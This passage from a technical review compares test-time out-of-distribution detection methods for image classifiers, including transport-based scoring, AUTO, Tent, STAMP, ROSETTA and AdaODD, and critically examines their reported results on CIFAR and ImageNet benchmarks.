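| Whole test set | 23.65% |

The fixed class totals explain much of the damage. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each class receives a thousandth of the mass, while each image in a batch of 16 holds a sixteenth. Even a clear photograph of a dog must therefore send more than 98% of its mass to other classes. In a batch of one, the image must send the same amount to every class, so the first part of the score is identical for all images. Liu, Tang and colleagues state that their approach "cannot provide real-time evaluations for individual test samples".

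MCM, a fixed detector that applies a softmax to CLIP's similarities between an image and the class names, missed 42.74% of the out-of-distribution images. OT-DETECTOR needed a batch of 128 images to match it. Giving MCM the same averaged crops makes the comparison fairer and lowered its miss rate to 38.67%. OT-DETECTOR then needed more than 256 images to beat it. NegLabel, a fixed detector that adds a large list of unrelated words to the class names, missed 25.40%, and only the whole-set version of OT-DETECTOR did better.

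Even that lead comes partly from tuning, because Liu, Tang and colleagues chose the best $\alpha$ separately for each outlier dataset. A deployed detector cannot do this without knowing which outliers to expect. In their results, the best single value of $\alpha$, 0.4, gives an average of 24.75%, which is less than one point better than NegLabel.

The other two transport methods seem to tolerate smaller batches. Ke and colleagues use batches of 512 by default, but with 32 images POT still averaged an AUROC of 93.18% on ImageNet with a vision transformer, about level with the best fixed competitor on far outliers. Feng and colleagues report that their entropy score beats SSD, a fixed detector based on distances to the training distribution, once the batch exceeds 32 inputs. But SSD is a weak baseline on that task, where it did worse than nearest-neighbour distance on both networks.

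### Linking test inputs in a graph

A detector can also judge each test input partly from neighbouring test inputs, without using class totals. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) studies long-tailed training data, in which a few classes have most of the images. In its CIFAR sets, the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. Detectors often mistake images from the rare classes for outliers.

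Their method links each image to the seven images with the most similar features. A graph convolutional network then repeatedly mixes each image's feature with those of its neighbours before classifying the image, and the maximum softmax probability is the detection score. The network learns its weights beforehand, using an auxiliary set of outliers. At test time the weights stay fixed and the method builds a new graph from the test inputs alone, so each score depends on which other inputs are present.

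On the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, the method missed 50.34% of outliers with the whole test set in one graph, 56.43% in batches of 4,096, and 77.66% in batches of 512. Classification accuracy also fell, from 62.97% on the whole set to 32.90% in batches of 512. Udayangani and colleagues trained a network of the same size without the graph, and it missed 53.88% of outliers. The graph therefore reduced missed outliers by about 3.5 percentage points on the whole set but increased them in batches of 4,096 or fewer.

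The ten-class version did better. It missed 16.43% in batches of 512, compared with 15.90% without the graph and 10.60% on the whole set. The number of images per class probably explains the difference. Even if all 512 images were ID, CIFAR-100 would have only about five per class, so most images could not have seven neighbours from their own class.

### What the mix of inputs does

A larger batch delays the answer. At one input per second, 1,024 inputs take 17 minutes to arrive. Storing features from earlier batches could shorten the wait, but the result would still depend on the mix of inputs.

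In their batch experiments, Ke and colleagues and Udayangani and colleagues drew each batch at random from a mixed test set, so large batches had similar shares of outliers and of each known class. A real stream may be much less even. A wildlife camera might record deer all night, and a transport method with fixed class totals would then have to send some of the deer to other classes, as happened to the ID input at (1, 0). Estimating the totals from the stream would avoid this, but a run of outliers that resemble deer would also raise the estimate for deer.

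The graph method has a related weakness. Its test sets contain equally many images of every class, even those rare in training. But a skin disease that is rare in a clinic's training data will usually be rare among its new patients too, so an image of it may have only images of other diseases as neighbours.

The method can fail when a batch contains too many outliers or too few. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that when ID inputs are sparse, the fixed totals push outliers onto the prototypes, which is one reason they added virtual outliers. But virtual outliers depend on the batch's mean, which is informative only if the batch contains outliers. Without the outlier in the first example, the mean of the two ID inputs is (5, 0). With $\omega = 2$, the virtual outlier for class A then lands exactly on class B and vice versa, so the two costs cancel and every input scores zero. With many classes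 the cancellation would not be exact, but in a bursty stream, where long stretches contain only ID inputs, the virtual outliers would often mark regions that contain no outliers.

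## Updating the network's weights during use

A correction on top of a fixed network can use only differences already present in the network's features. If an unfamiliar animal gets almost the same feature as a dog, neither a regression nor a transport plan can separate the two. Further training on the test stream can change the features, but it can also change how the network classifies in-distribution inputs.

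### How AUTO learns from the stream

*AUTO* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "test-time OOD detection" for this kind of learning during use. Its detector, also called AUTO, builds on outlier exposure, which trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for each outlier in a collected set. The collected outliers may differ from those that arrive later, so AUTO takes its outliers from the test stream.

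AUTO handles one input at a time. It first computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the maximum softmax probability on training images, then sets an inner and an outer margin:

$$m_{\text{in}} = \mu + k_1\sigma, \qquad m_{\text{out}} = \mu - k_2\sigma.$$

AUTO treats inputs that score above the inner margin as ID and those that score below the outer margin as outliers, and it ignores anything in between. Yang and colleagues use $k_1=0$ and $k_2=3$ for most networks. On CIFAR-100, the training images' scores have a mean of 0.9977 and a standard deviation of 0.0111, so the margins are about 0.998 and 0.964. The network classifies only 77.5% of the test images correctly, so many ID images probably score below 0.964. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter mislabels some ID inputs at first.

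The outer margin falls as AUTO runs, because each pseudo-outlier's score enters a running average that becomes the new margin. If the margin is 0.90 after nine pseudo-outliers, a tenth with a score of 0.40 lowers it to 0.85. Yang and colleagues chose a falling margin because training on outliers reduces the network's confidence on all inputs. For the same reason, a detection threshold chosen before deployment would probably flag more and more ID inputs as outliers. The missed-outlier rate doesn't measure this problem, because its threshold moves with the ID scores.

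For each pseudo-outlier, AUTO takes two training steps on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{id}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SC}}.$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}$ pushes the prediction for the pseudo-outlier towards equal probabilities for all classes.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on a memory of one image per class. The memory starts with random training images. When a pseudo-ID input arrives, it replaces the stored image of its predicted class.
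- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SC}}$ is a consistency term. It compares the predicted class with that of a frozen copy of the original network. If the two differ, the loss is the new class's probability minus the old class's probability, plus a constant $\phi$.

The consistency term helps when a pseudo-outlier is actually an ID image, because it favours the original class even as the probabilities flatten. Yang and colleagues describe $\phi$ as a margin and tune it, but in the formula as written it is an added constant, so it cannot affect the training steps.

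The memory matters much more than the consistency term. On CIFAR-100, training on pseudo-outliers alone reduced ID accuracy, the share of ID inputs that the network classifies correctly, from 77.51% to 65.92%. This loss of earlier learning is called catastrophic forgetting. The network also missed 60.26% of outliers. With the memory, accuracy was 77.55% and the missed-outlier rate fell to 12.54%. Adding the consistency term improved these figures only slightly, to 77.90% and 11.85%.

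The choice of weights matters too:

| Weights updated | Outliers missed | ID accuracy | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.53% | 77.51% | 1× |
| Final classification layer | 80.01% | 78.02% | 1.5× |
| Batch normalisation layers | 20.21% | 77.32% | 3.1× |
| Last feature block | 11.85% | 77.90% | 3.4× |
| All | 35.46% | 64.57% | 11.2× |

Updating only the final layer doesn't change the features and barely helps. AUTO updates the last feature block, which raises the time per input from about 5 to 17 milliseconds. Each training step on CIFAR-100 uses a memory of 100 images. On ImageNet the memory holds 1,000, so a step should take considerably longer.

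### AUTO's results and the share of outliers

The next table gives missed-outlier rates, averaged over six outlier datasets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet. The middle column shows the best competing method trained without real outliers.

| Test | Softmax | Best fixed detector | AUTO | ID accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 46.49% | 18.14% | 6.47% | 94.87%, 94.98% |
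| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 83.53% | 71.33% | 11.85% | 77.51%, 77.90% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.74% | 28.57% | 13.47% | 76.12%, 73.38% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 62.59% | 37.36% | 19.54% | 78.01%, 79.45% |

These gains are much larger than those from regression. On another CIFAR-100 network, AUTO missed an average of 17.55% of outliers, while the linear fit of Fan and colleagues missed 62.00%. But AUTO's miss rate varied widely between outlier datasets. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, it missed 0.96% of images of house numbers and 46.27% of images from Places365, a collection of scenes.

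AUTO also had plenty of outliers to learn from, since they made up half of the CIFAR streams. Yang and colleagues varied this share on CIFAR-100:

| Outliers in the stream | Textures missed | Places365 missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any share, no updates | 78.55% | 81.50% |
| 10% | 44.86% | 77.80% |
| 30% | 23.05% | 52.87% |
| 50% | 19.11% | 47.54% |
| 70% | 16.49% | 46.34% |
| 90% | 23.50% | 42.12% |

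With 10% outliers, AUTO was less than four points better on Places365 than the network without updates. When outliers are rare, they trigger few useful updates, and ID inputs probably make up more of the pseudo-outliers. In a stream with no outliers, every pseudo-outlier would be an ID input. Yang and colleagues suggest that the worse result for textures with 90% outliers comes from outliers entering the ID memory.

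Changing the type of outlier did little harm to AUTO's detection. After processing a stream of resized scene images from another dataset, AUTO missed 51.75% of Places365 images, about the same as when it processed Places365 first.

### When known classes change appearance

In the tests above, the ID images are as clean as the training images. In use, fog or a dirty lens may alter images of familiar objects too. This is covariate shift, a change in appearance that leaves the class the same, so the altered images still count as ID.

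AUTO fails under covariate shift. Yang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions to the CIFAR-100 test images, with Places365 as outliers. AUROC was 54.25% for softmax and 3.20% for AUTO, meaning that AUTO scored nearly every outlier as more in-distribution than nearly every corrupted ID image. This is probably because the corrupted images scored low, so AUTO trained the network to reject them. In a separate test, AUTO separated corrupted CIFAR-100 images from clean ones with an AUROC of 98.69%.

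Test-time adaptation methods update a classifier to keep it accurate under covariate shift, usually assuming that every input belongs to a known class. Open-set test-time adaptation drops this assumption and aims to classify covariate-shifted ID inputs while rejecting outliers.

### Why entropy minimisation makes outliers look familiar

Tent, a widely used adaptation method from 2021, makes the network's predictions more confident by minimising their entropy, the same measure of spread that Feng and colleagues applied to transport plans. It normalises each layer with the mean and variance of the test batch, then adjusts only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers. Minimising entropy tends to help with a blurred image of a dog, because "dog" is often still the leading class and the update increases its lead. But softmax probabilities must add up to one over the known classes,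 so an outlier's entropy can fall only if some known class gains probability.

The updates can affect outliers even when the method trains only on ID inputs, because all inputs pass through the same weights. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, trace this to the length of the feature. The leading class $y$ has the logit

$$f_y(x) = \lVert w_y\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert \cos\theta_y,$$

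where $w_y$ is the final layer's weight vector for the class and $\theta_y$ is the angle between it and the feature $z$. Tent keeps $w_y$ fixed. It can therefore raise confidence by turning the feature towards $w_y$ or by making the feature longer. In tests with corrupted CIFAR-10 images and house numbers, features grew steadily longer during adaptation, for outliers as well as ID inputs.

A three-class example shows the effect of doubling every feature's length, which doubles the logits.

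| Input | Logits | Top probability | Top probability after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 87% |
| Outlier | 1, 0.5, 0 | 51% | 67% |

The network is now as confident on the outlier as it was on the ID input before, so the outlier would pass a 60% threshold that it used to fail. The ID input still ranks higher, so AUROC would not change. For the ranking to get worse, confidence has to rise more on outliers than on ID inputs. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, saw signs of this in a stream with two outlier batches between ID batches. The loss fell by an average of 0.0182 on outliers and 0.0035 on ID inputs, although individual changes varied much more than that.

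The damage to the ranking can be severe. *STAMP* (Yu, Sheng et al., 2024) tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C with noise images as outliers. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 77.4%, but AUROC fell from 70.4% to 48.7%, slightly worse than chance.

Li and Shelhamer also tested removing the constraint that probabilities add up to one. They gave each class a separate sigmoid output, which turns that class's logit into a probability independently of the others, and retrained the final layer on the training data. Entropy can then also fall because every class becomes less likely. With house numbers as outliers on CIFAR-10-C, Tent lowered AUROC from 77.89% to 70.02% with softmax but raised it from 80.63% to 83.01% with sigmoids. Accuracy was almost the same, at 85.26% and 85.08%. This is good evidence that the softmax constraint causes much of the harm.

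### STAMP's memory of reliable inputs

STAMP keeps entropy minimisation but applies it to a memory of selected test images instead of the incoming batch. For each image, it averages the network's predictions over 16 altered copies, such as crops and mirror images. The image enters the memory if it passes two tests:

- The averaged prediction has low entropy.
- Its leading class is the same as the original network's.

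STAMP's memory holds 64 images. When it is full, STAMP discards an image from the class that has appeared most often in recent updates. This stops entropy minimisation from gradually pushing the network towards predicting the same few classes for every image.

The tests are loose in practice. The entropy limit on CIFAR-100 is 90% of the maximum possible entropy, so only very uncertain predictions fail. On ImageNet, Yu and colleagues dropped the class test because it would have excluded too many images.

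STAMP also gives uncertain images less weight. If stored image $i$ has entropy $H_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_i w_i H_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_i = e^{-H_i}.$$

Images with entropies of 0.1 and 1.5 would get 80% and 20% of the weight. The training step also accounts for how the weights change with entropy, which gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial H_k} = \frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}\,(1 + \mathcal{L} - H_k).$$

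The derivative is negative when $H_k > 1 + \mathcal{L}$, so making that image's prediction less certain lowers the loss. In the example, $\mathcal{L}$ is about 0.38, so the step raises the second image's entropy. An outlier that enters the memory with a very uncertain prediction can therefore become easier to detect, while one with a confident prediction becomes even more confident.

STAMP also makes its updates more cautious by looking for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly, and by shrinking the step size over a preset number of batches. The shrinking steps suit a single change in conditions better than continuing drift.

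Yu and colleagues tested streams with 20% outliers. The table averages over 15 corruptions and four outlier datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C AUROC | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.3% | 66.3% | 35.8% | 52.0% |
| Batch statistics only | 77.5% | 74.0% | 51.3% | 74.0% |
| Tent | 80.1% | 57.9% | 53.2% | 66.8% |
| STAMP | 81.6% | 80.9% | 62.3% | 84.7% |

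The method in the second row recomputes the normalisation statistics from each test batch and trains nothing. It accounts for most of the accuracy gain on CIFAR-10-C and also improves detection. Tent's training then adds 2.6 points of accuracy but lowers AUROC by 16 points. Any method that updates weights should therefore have to beat recomputing the statistics alone, as well as the unadapted network.

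STAMP outperforms batch statistics alone, but by less when the outliers are similar to the in-distribution images. When Yu and colleagues held out two CIFAR-10 classes as outliers, STAMP's AUROC was 69.4%, compared with 66.9% for batch statistics.

On CIFAR-100-C with house numbers as outliers, removing STAMP's memory lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 59.3% and AUROC from 82.1% to 77.7%. Removing the entropy weights reduced accuracy less but lowered AUROC further, to 75.1%. One drawback of STAMP is the computation it requires, since it makes predictions for 16 copies of every input.

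### The trade-off between accuracy and detection

UniEnt, another method from 2024, also trains on suspected outliers. It fits two bell curves to the scores in a batch to separate likely ID inputs from likely outliers, then minimises entropy for the first group and maximises it for the second. An ID input placed in the wrong group therefore pushes the network towards uncertainty about a class it should recognise. Rather than maximising entropy, some open-world methods add new reference features for suspected unknown classes.

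Even when Zhao and colleagues used the true labels to choose the best entropy threshold, it correctly sorted only 76% of inputs as ID or outliers on CIFAR-10-C, 70% on CIFAR-100-C and 67% on ImageNet-C. They argue that the conflict resulting from these errors forces a choice between classifying ID inputs well and detecting outliers.

Their remedy, ROSETTA, drops entropy maximisation and adds two losses. For suspected ID inputs, an angular loss of $1-\cos(z,\mu_c)$ turns the feature towards $\mu_c$, a running average of features assigned to the predicted class $c$. This raises confidence without requiring a longer feature. For suspected outliers, a norm loss shrinks $\lVert z\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the feature's entries. Shrinking a feature reduces confidence but need not change which class scores highest, so an ID input mistaken for an outlier may still be classified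 correctly. ROSETTA still minimises entropy on suspected ID inputs and updates only the normalisation layers.

The table shows accuracy followed by AUROC. The outliers are images of house numbers for CIFAR and ImageNet-O images for ImageNet, corrupted in the same way as the ID images. The unadapted CIFAR networks are more accurate than STAMP's because their training included heavily altered images.

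| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.73%, 77.89% | 53.25%, 60.55% | 28.21%, 49.63% |
| Batch statistics only | 84.20%, 80.40% | 57.16%, 72.45% | 43.57%, 55.89% |
| Tent | 79.38%, 65.39% | 54.74%, 65.00% | 45.82%, 51.34% |
| Tent with UniEnt | 84.31%, 92.28% | 59.07%, 89.28% | 47.53%, 56.33% |
| Tent with ROSETTA | 84.34%, 93.75% | 59.39%, 91.54% | 48.01%, 57.35% |

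ROSETTA outperforms UniEnt on both measures in all three tests, though mostly by small amounts. Detection on ImageNet-C remains very poor. ROSETTA missed 95.08% of outliers there, and a detector that scored at random would miss 95%.

ROSETTA still involves a trade-off between accuracy and outlier detection. On CIFAR-10-C, adding the norm loss raised AUROC from 85.63% to 93.75% but lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 84.34%. The norm loss is based on the premise that outliers have shorter features, but on Tiny-ImageNet-C, a 200-class dataset, outliers initially had longer features than corrupted ID images. Zhao and colleagues could not explain why.

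A later comparison casts some doubt on ROSETTA's lead. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 85.06% for ROSETTA on CIFAR-10-C and 92.15% for UniEnt. The UniEnt result nearly matches the earlier one. The ROSETTA result is close to the 85.63% that Zhao and colleagues found without the norm loss, so a weaker setting of that loss might explain ROSETTA's lower score.

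Hu and colleagues' own method, UAPA, achieved 84.53% accuracy and 96.18% AUROC in the same test. It goes back to maximising entropy for suspected outliers, but uses a different filter, which combines the updated network's uncertainty with a similarity score from a copy of the original network whose learned weights stay fixed. If these results hold up, better filtering may matter more than avoiding entropy maximisation. But Hu and colleagues were comparing their own method with a competitor, as Zhao and colleagues were when they tested UniEnt.

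Li and Shelhamer had no such stake in the open-set methods they compared, although they proposed the sigmoid variant. In their CIFAR-10-C benchmark, SoTTA, which adapts only to confident inputs, had the highest accuracy (86.28%) but the lowest AUROC (68.13%). UniEnt had one of the best AUROCs (87.22%), with 84.64% accuracy. These accuracies include ID inputs that a detector would reject. When Li and Shelhamer set UniEnt's threshold to balance the two goals, it rejected 89.54% of outliers, but the share of ID inputs that it both accepted and classified correctly fell to 65.22%.

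### Errors that stay in the weights

Rescoring inputs and updating weights can both cause an ID input to be wrongly rejected, but only updating weights can change the classifier's answer. AUTO's updates on a stream of unlabelled images lowered the ImageNet ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.74 points, which Yang and colleagues consider acceptable. A hospital that validated a classifier before installing it might disagree, because the network in use would no longer be the one it tested.

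ROSETTA and UniEnt can also be less accurate than Tent when the data contains no outliers. On CIFAR-10-C without outliers, Tent reached 85.85% accuracy, ROSETTA 84.01% and UniEnt 83.26%. ROSETTA and UniEnt still treat some inputs as outliers, though all of them are in-distribution here. On ImageNet-C, ROSETTA was slightly more accurate than Tent, so the effect varies with the dataset.

Mistakes can also build up. Li and Shelhamer ran methods through all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in turn without resetting the weights. The original network's accuracy was 18.2%. Tent's was 9.64% without outliers, 5.61% when half of each batch came from ImageNet-O, and 2.46% when half of each batch was textures. Tent's accuracy collapsed even without outliers, and outliers made the collapse worse. Sigmoid outputs, which had helped detection on CIFAR-10-C, did not prevent it. UniEnt stayed at about 35% accuracy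 with either kind of outlier, so careful filtering can make a large difference over a long run.

An operator can delete a wrong entry from a memory, but its effect on the weights remains, mixed with the effects of every other update. An attacker who controls some of the inputs could cause such errors on purpose. Lu and colleagues note that some security-sensitive settings don't allow any changes to the model. In other settings, an operator can restore a saved copy of the original weights, but this also discards any useful adaptation, and it is hard to know when to reset without labels.

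## Adding test features to a nearest-neighbour bank

A detector can learn from the test stream by storing the features of test inputs, without changing any weights. AdaODD, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, extends the fixed nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues by adding test features to the bank of training features and comparing later inputs with both.

### The algorithm

Before testing, AdaODD scales every training feature to length one and stores it in the bank with a weight, called its scale, of 1. It also sets a threshold $\lambda$ that 95% of held-out ID inputs pass. For each test input $x$, it then

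1. computes the feature $z$ and scales it to length one,
2. finds the $k$ bank entries $z_{(1)}, \dots, z_{(k)}$ closest to $z$, with scales $s_{(1)}, \dots, s_{(k)}$,
3. computes the score
$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}\,\lVert z - z_{(i)}\rVert_2,$$
4. accepts the input if $S(x) > \lambda$,
5. stores $z$ with scale $\kappa \geq 1$ if $S(x) < \gamma\lambda$, or with scale 1 if $S(x) > \lambda/\gamma$.

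The margin $\gamma \geq 1$ keeps doubtful inputs out of the bank. Scores and $\lambda$ are both negative. With $\lambda=-1$ and $\gamma=1.5$, AdaODD stores an input as an outlier if it scores below −1.5 and as ID if it scores above −0.67. It still classifies inputs in between but doesn't store them. Setting $\gamma=1$ removes this filter.

AdaODD works like a fixed nearest-neighbour detector until it stores its first test feature. It therefore has a usable score from the start, unlike the rule that began with an empty outlier store.

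Several of the same researchers had already built *AdaNPC* (2023), a classifier that stores test features in a bank of this kind. AdaNPC assumes the classes stay the same and only their appearance changes, so it has no outliers to represent. AdaODD's main additions are the margin and the scale.

### Why stored outliers need a larger scale

Zhang and colleagues explain the scale with a small example. The bank holds training features at [0, 0] and [1, 1], the threshold is −1, and $k=1$. The test input is an outlier at [2, 2]. The first three rows of the table show its score before and after the bank gains another outlier at [2.5, 2.5]. The last two rows extend the example to an ID input.

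| Input | Nearest entry | Distance | Scale | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier [2, 2] | Training feature [1, 1] | 1.41 | 1 | −1.41 | Rejected |
| Outlier [2, 2] | Stored outlier [2.5, 2.5] | 0.71 | 1 | −0.71 | Accepted |
| Outlier [2, 2] | Stored outlier [2.5, 2.5] | 0.71 | 3 | −2.12 | Rejected |
| ID [0, −0.6] | Training feature [0, 0] | 0.60 | 1 | −0.60 | Accepted |
| ID [0, −0.6] | ID feature stored as an outlier [0, −1.1] | 0.50 | 3 | −1.50 | Rejected |

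Without a larger scale, storing one outlier makes the next one look familiar. Any $\kappa$ above 1.41 corrects this here.

The same scale causes errors when the stored feature is really ID. An unusual ID input at [0, −1.1] is 1.1 away from the nearest training feature, so it scores −1.1. With $\gamma=1$, AdaODD rejects it and stores it with scale 3. The ordinary ID input at [0, −0.6] is now closer to this wrong entry than to any training feature, so AdaODD rejects it too. AdaODD also stores this second input with scale 3, which can cause more rejections.

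The correction fails very close to a stored outlier, because the score is still a distance multiplied by $\kappa$. With $\kappa=3$, any input within 0.33 of the stored outlier scores above −1 and passes. An exact copy of a stored outlier scores 0, the highest possible score, however large $\kappa$ is. Averaging over more neighbours reduces this problem, since the others are usually further away. (The example also skips the scaling to length one. With it, [1, 1], [2, 2] and [2.5, 2.5] would all become the same point.)

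With many neighbours, a single stored outlier has little influence. If $m$ of the $k$ neighbours are stored outliers and all $k$ are equally far away, the stored outliers multiply the score by

$$1 + (\kappa-1)\frac{m}{k}.$$

Zhang and colleagues use $k=50$ and $\kappa=5$ for CIFAR-10, so doubling the score takes 13 stored outliers. For ImageNet they use $k=1000$ and $\kappa=10$, and doubling the score takes about 111. The bank might never store that many outliers of a rare kind. In their simulation with Gaussian data, a few known outliers sharply reduced misses, but they set both $k$ and $\kappa$ to 100, so one stored outlier roughly doubles the score.

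### The maximum-likelihood argument

Zhang and colleagues also derive the weighted distance from a likelihood. They treat training features as high-confidence ID examples and stored outliers as low-confidence ID examples, and they want a score proportional to the log-probability that an input is ID. Their maximum-likelihood analysis gives

$$S(x) \propto \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{training}} \log p_{\text{high}}(x \mid x_i) + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{stored}} \log p_{\text{low}}(x \mid x_j).$$

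They assume that both densities fall exponentially with the distance $r$ from the reference point:

$$p_{\text{high}} \propto e^{-ar}, \qquad p_{\text{low}} \propto e^{-br}, \qquad 0 < a < b.$$

The logarithms are then $-ar$ and $-br$, apart from constants. Keeping only the $k$ nearest entries and dividing by $a$ gives AdaODD's score up to the factor $1/k$, with $\kappa = b/a$. The derivation leaves out test inputs stored as ID, on the assumption that they add little to a large training set. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* supports this assumption, finding that adding thousands of true ID features to a bank changed AUROC by less than half a point.

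Dropping the normalising constants can change how inputs are ranked, because inputs differ in how many stored outliers they have as neighbours. Zhang and colleagues want a low-confidence reference point to give a lower density than a high-confidence one at the same distance. But a density has to integrate to one, so the low-confidence density, which falls faster, must start higher. In one dimension with $a=1$ and $b=3$, it is 1.5 at distance zero, compared with 0.5 for the high-confidence density, and it stays higher up to a distance of 0.55.

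Adding logarithms also means multiplying the densities around the neighbours, whereas a standard density estimate adds them. The derivation assumes that the true labels of the stored features are known, but AdaODD has only predicted labels. Zhang and colleagues isolate the part of the score caused by wrong predictions and use it to argue for storing only confident outliers, but they don't bound it. The derivation therefore gives a reason for weighting distances but no guarantee about error rates.

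### Main results

The table gives average missed-outlier rates. Fixed nearest-neighbour distance was the best baseline in every row, ahead of softmax, energy and ODIN where Zhang and colleagues included them. Contrastive training pulls images of the same class together in feature space.

| Test | Fixed nearest neighbours | AdaODD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 30.77% | 7.24% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive training | 11.07% | 5.51% |
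| CIFAR-10, contrastive training, harder outliers | 29.11% | 20.52% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 53.97% | 15.97% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 38.01% | 16.11% |

According to the abstract, AdaODD reduces the share of outliers missed by 23.23% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet. Both figures are percentage points, and the CIFAR-10 results in the table differ by 23.53 points, not 23.23. In relative terms, AdaODD missed 76% fewer outliers on CIFAR-10 and 70% fewer on ImageNet.

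The gain was small for outliers that closely resemble the known classes. With CIFAR-100 images as outliers for CIFAR-10, the missed-outlier rate fell from 38.83% to 34.73%. On ImageNet it fell further, from 59.00% to 4.48% for iNaturalist (plant and animal photographs) and from 76.28% to 33.59% for scenes from Places.

Zhang and colleagues also built adaptive baselines that train the network on each detected outlier. The best of these, based on nearest-neighbour distance, missed 20.76% of outliers on four CIFAR-10 outlier datasets, compared with 25.74% without training and 7.17% for AdaODD. It took 24.85 milliseconds per image, about four times as long as AdaODD. Training made the energy score slightly worse. These baselines may be weak because they update the network on one detected outlier at a time. Some of their error rates are also simple fractions (50.00%, 60.00%, 16.67%), which may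 mean that they come from few images.

### A stream of outliers only

In the main experiments, the detector sets its threshold on ID data and then receives only outliers, so a detector that gradually rejected everything would do very well. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues ran the ID data through the final bank and measured how much of it AdaODD still accepted. The next table shows the results on ImageNet for different margins.

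| Margin $\gamma$ | Outliers missed | Places images missed | ID inputs accepted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no filter) | 15.97% | 33.59% | 93.2% |
| 1.1 | 30.16% | 59.07% | 94.4% |
| 1.2 | 37.81% | 69.75% | 94.6% |
| ∞ (nothing stored) | 54.32% | 77.09% | 95.0% |

AdaODD's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 7%, which probably explains at most a small part of the improvement.

But the headline ImageNet result uses no filter, and a margin of only 1.1 nearly doubles the missed-outlier rate. The margin is meant to stop ID inputs from entering the bank as outliers. This stream has no ID inputs, so the test can't show which margin would be best in deployment. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that too small a margin could also harm detection. They attribute this to storing inputs as outliers that may not be outliers. But that stream also consisted only of outliers, so a more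 likely cause is that some outliers were accepted and stored as ID.

Suppose instead that a mixed stream contains 10,000 inputs, 100 of them outliers, and that the detector starts with the error rates of the fixed version on ImageNet. Without a filter, about 495 ID inputs and 46 outliers would enter the bank with the outlier scale, so more than 90% of those entries would be wrong. This estimate ignores how early wrong entries affect later ones.

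The size of the ImageNet bank is also unclear. On all four datasets, the results for "nothing stored" are identical to those Sun and colleagues published for a bank with only 1% of the training features. Zhang and colleagues may simply have copied them. If AdaODD also used the smaller bank, stored outliers would have made up a much larger share of it. Sun and colleagues reduce $k$ to 10 for a bank of that size. With that $k$ and $\kappa=10$, two stored outliers would be enough to more than double the score.

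### Scale, neighbours and normalisation

Increasing $\kappa$ always improved detection on CIFAR-10 but made AdaODD reject more ID inputs. On ImageNet, the effect on ID inputs was small, and acceptance stayed above 93% at $\kappa=10$.

How neighbours are combined matters more when test features are added to the bank than when the bank is fixed. With a fixed bank, Sun and colleagues found that the distance to the $k$-th neighbour and the average distance to all $k$ worked about equally well. In AdaODD, using only the $k$-th neighbour missed the fewest outliers, but ID acceptance usually fell below 90%, probably because one entry with a large scale can then decide the whole score. The median kept ID acceptance high but detected outliers poorly. Zhang and colleagues chose the average as a compromise.

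They suggest setting $k$ to about 1% of the training set, but the values they use, 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, are closer to 0.1%. Without scaling features to length one, the missed-outlier rate on ImageNet rose by 66.2 percentage points.

### Stream order and mixed inputs

Zhang and colleagues tried three other streams with CIFAR-10. The first presents four outlier datasets in the order of the columns below, without resetting the bank between them. The second shuffles the four together. The third mixes one outlier dataset at a time with CIFAR-10's validation images. The table gives missed-outlier rates.

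| Stream | House numbers | LSUN scenes | iSUN scenes | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed detector | 24.53% | 25.29% | 25.55% | 27.57% |
| One outlier dataset | 2.17% | 5.80% | 4.90% | 15.82% |
| Four in turn | 2.17% | 5.37% | 2.10% | 3.83% |
| Four shuffled | 1.13% | 5.17% | 2.59% | 5.69% |
| One dataset with ID images | 2.32% | 5.48% | 4.87% | 14.97% |

Detection on Textures improved most when other kinds of outliers came earlier in the stream. Part of this gain could come from the bank rejecting more inputs of every kind, including ID ones, as it fills. Zhang and colleagues don't report ID acceptance rates for these streams, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

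The last row is the best evidence that AdaODD can work in practice, because ID images barely changed the missed-outlier rate. The false-alarm rate matters just as much, but it is missing. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold on CIFAR-10's training images, which tend to score higher than new ID images because their own features are in the bank. The threshold may therefore have rejected more than 5% of new ID images, which would also have lowered the missed-outlier rate.

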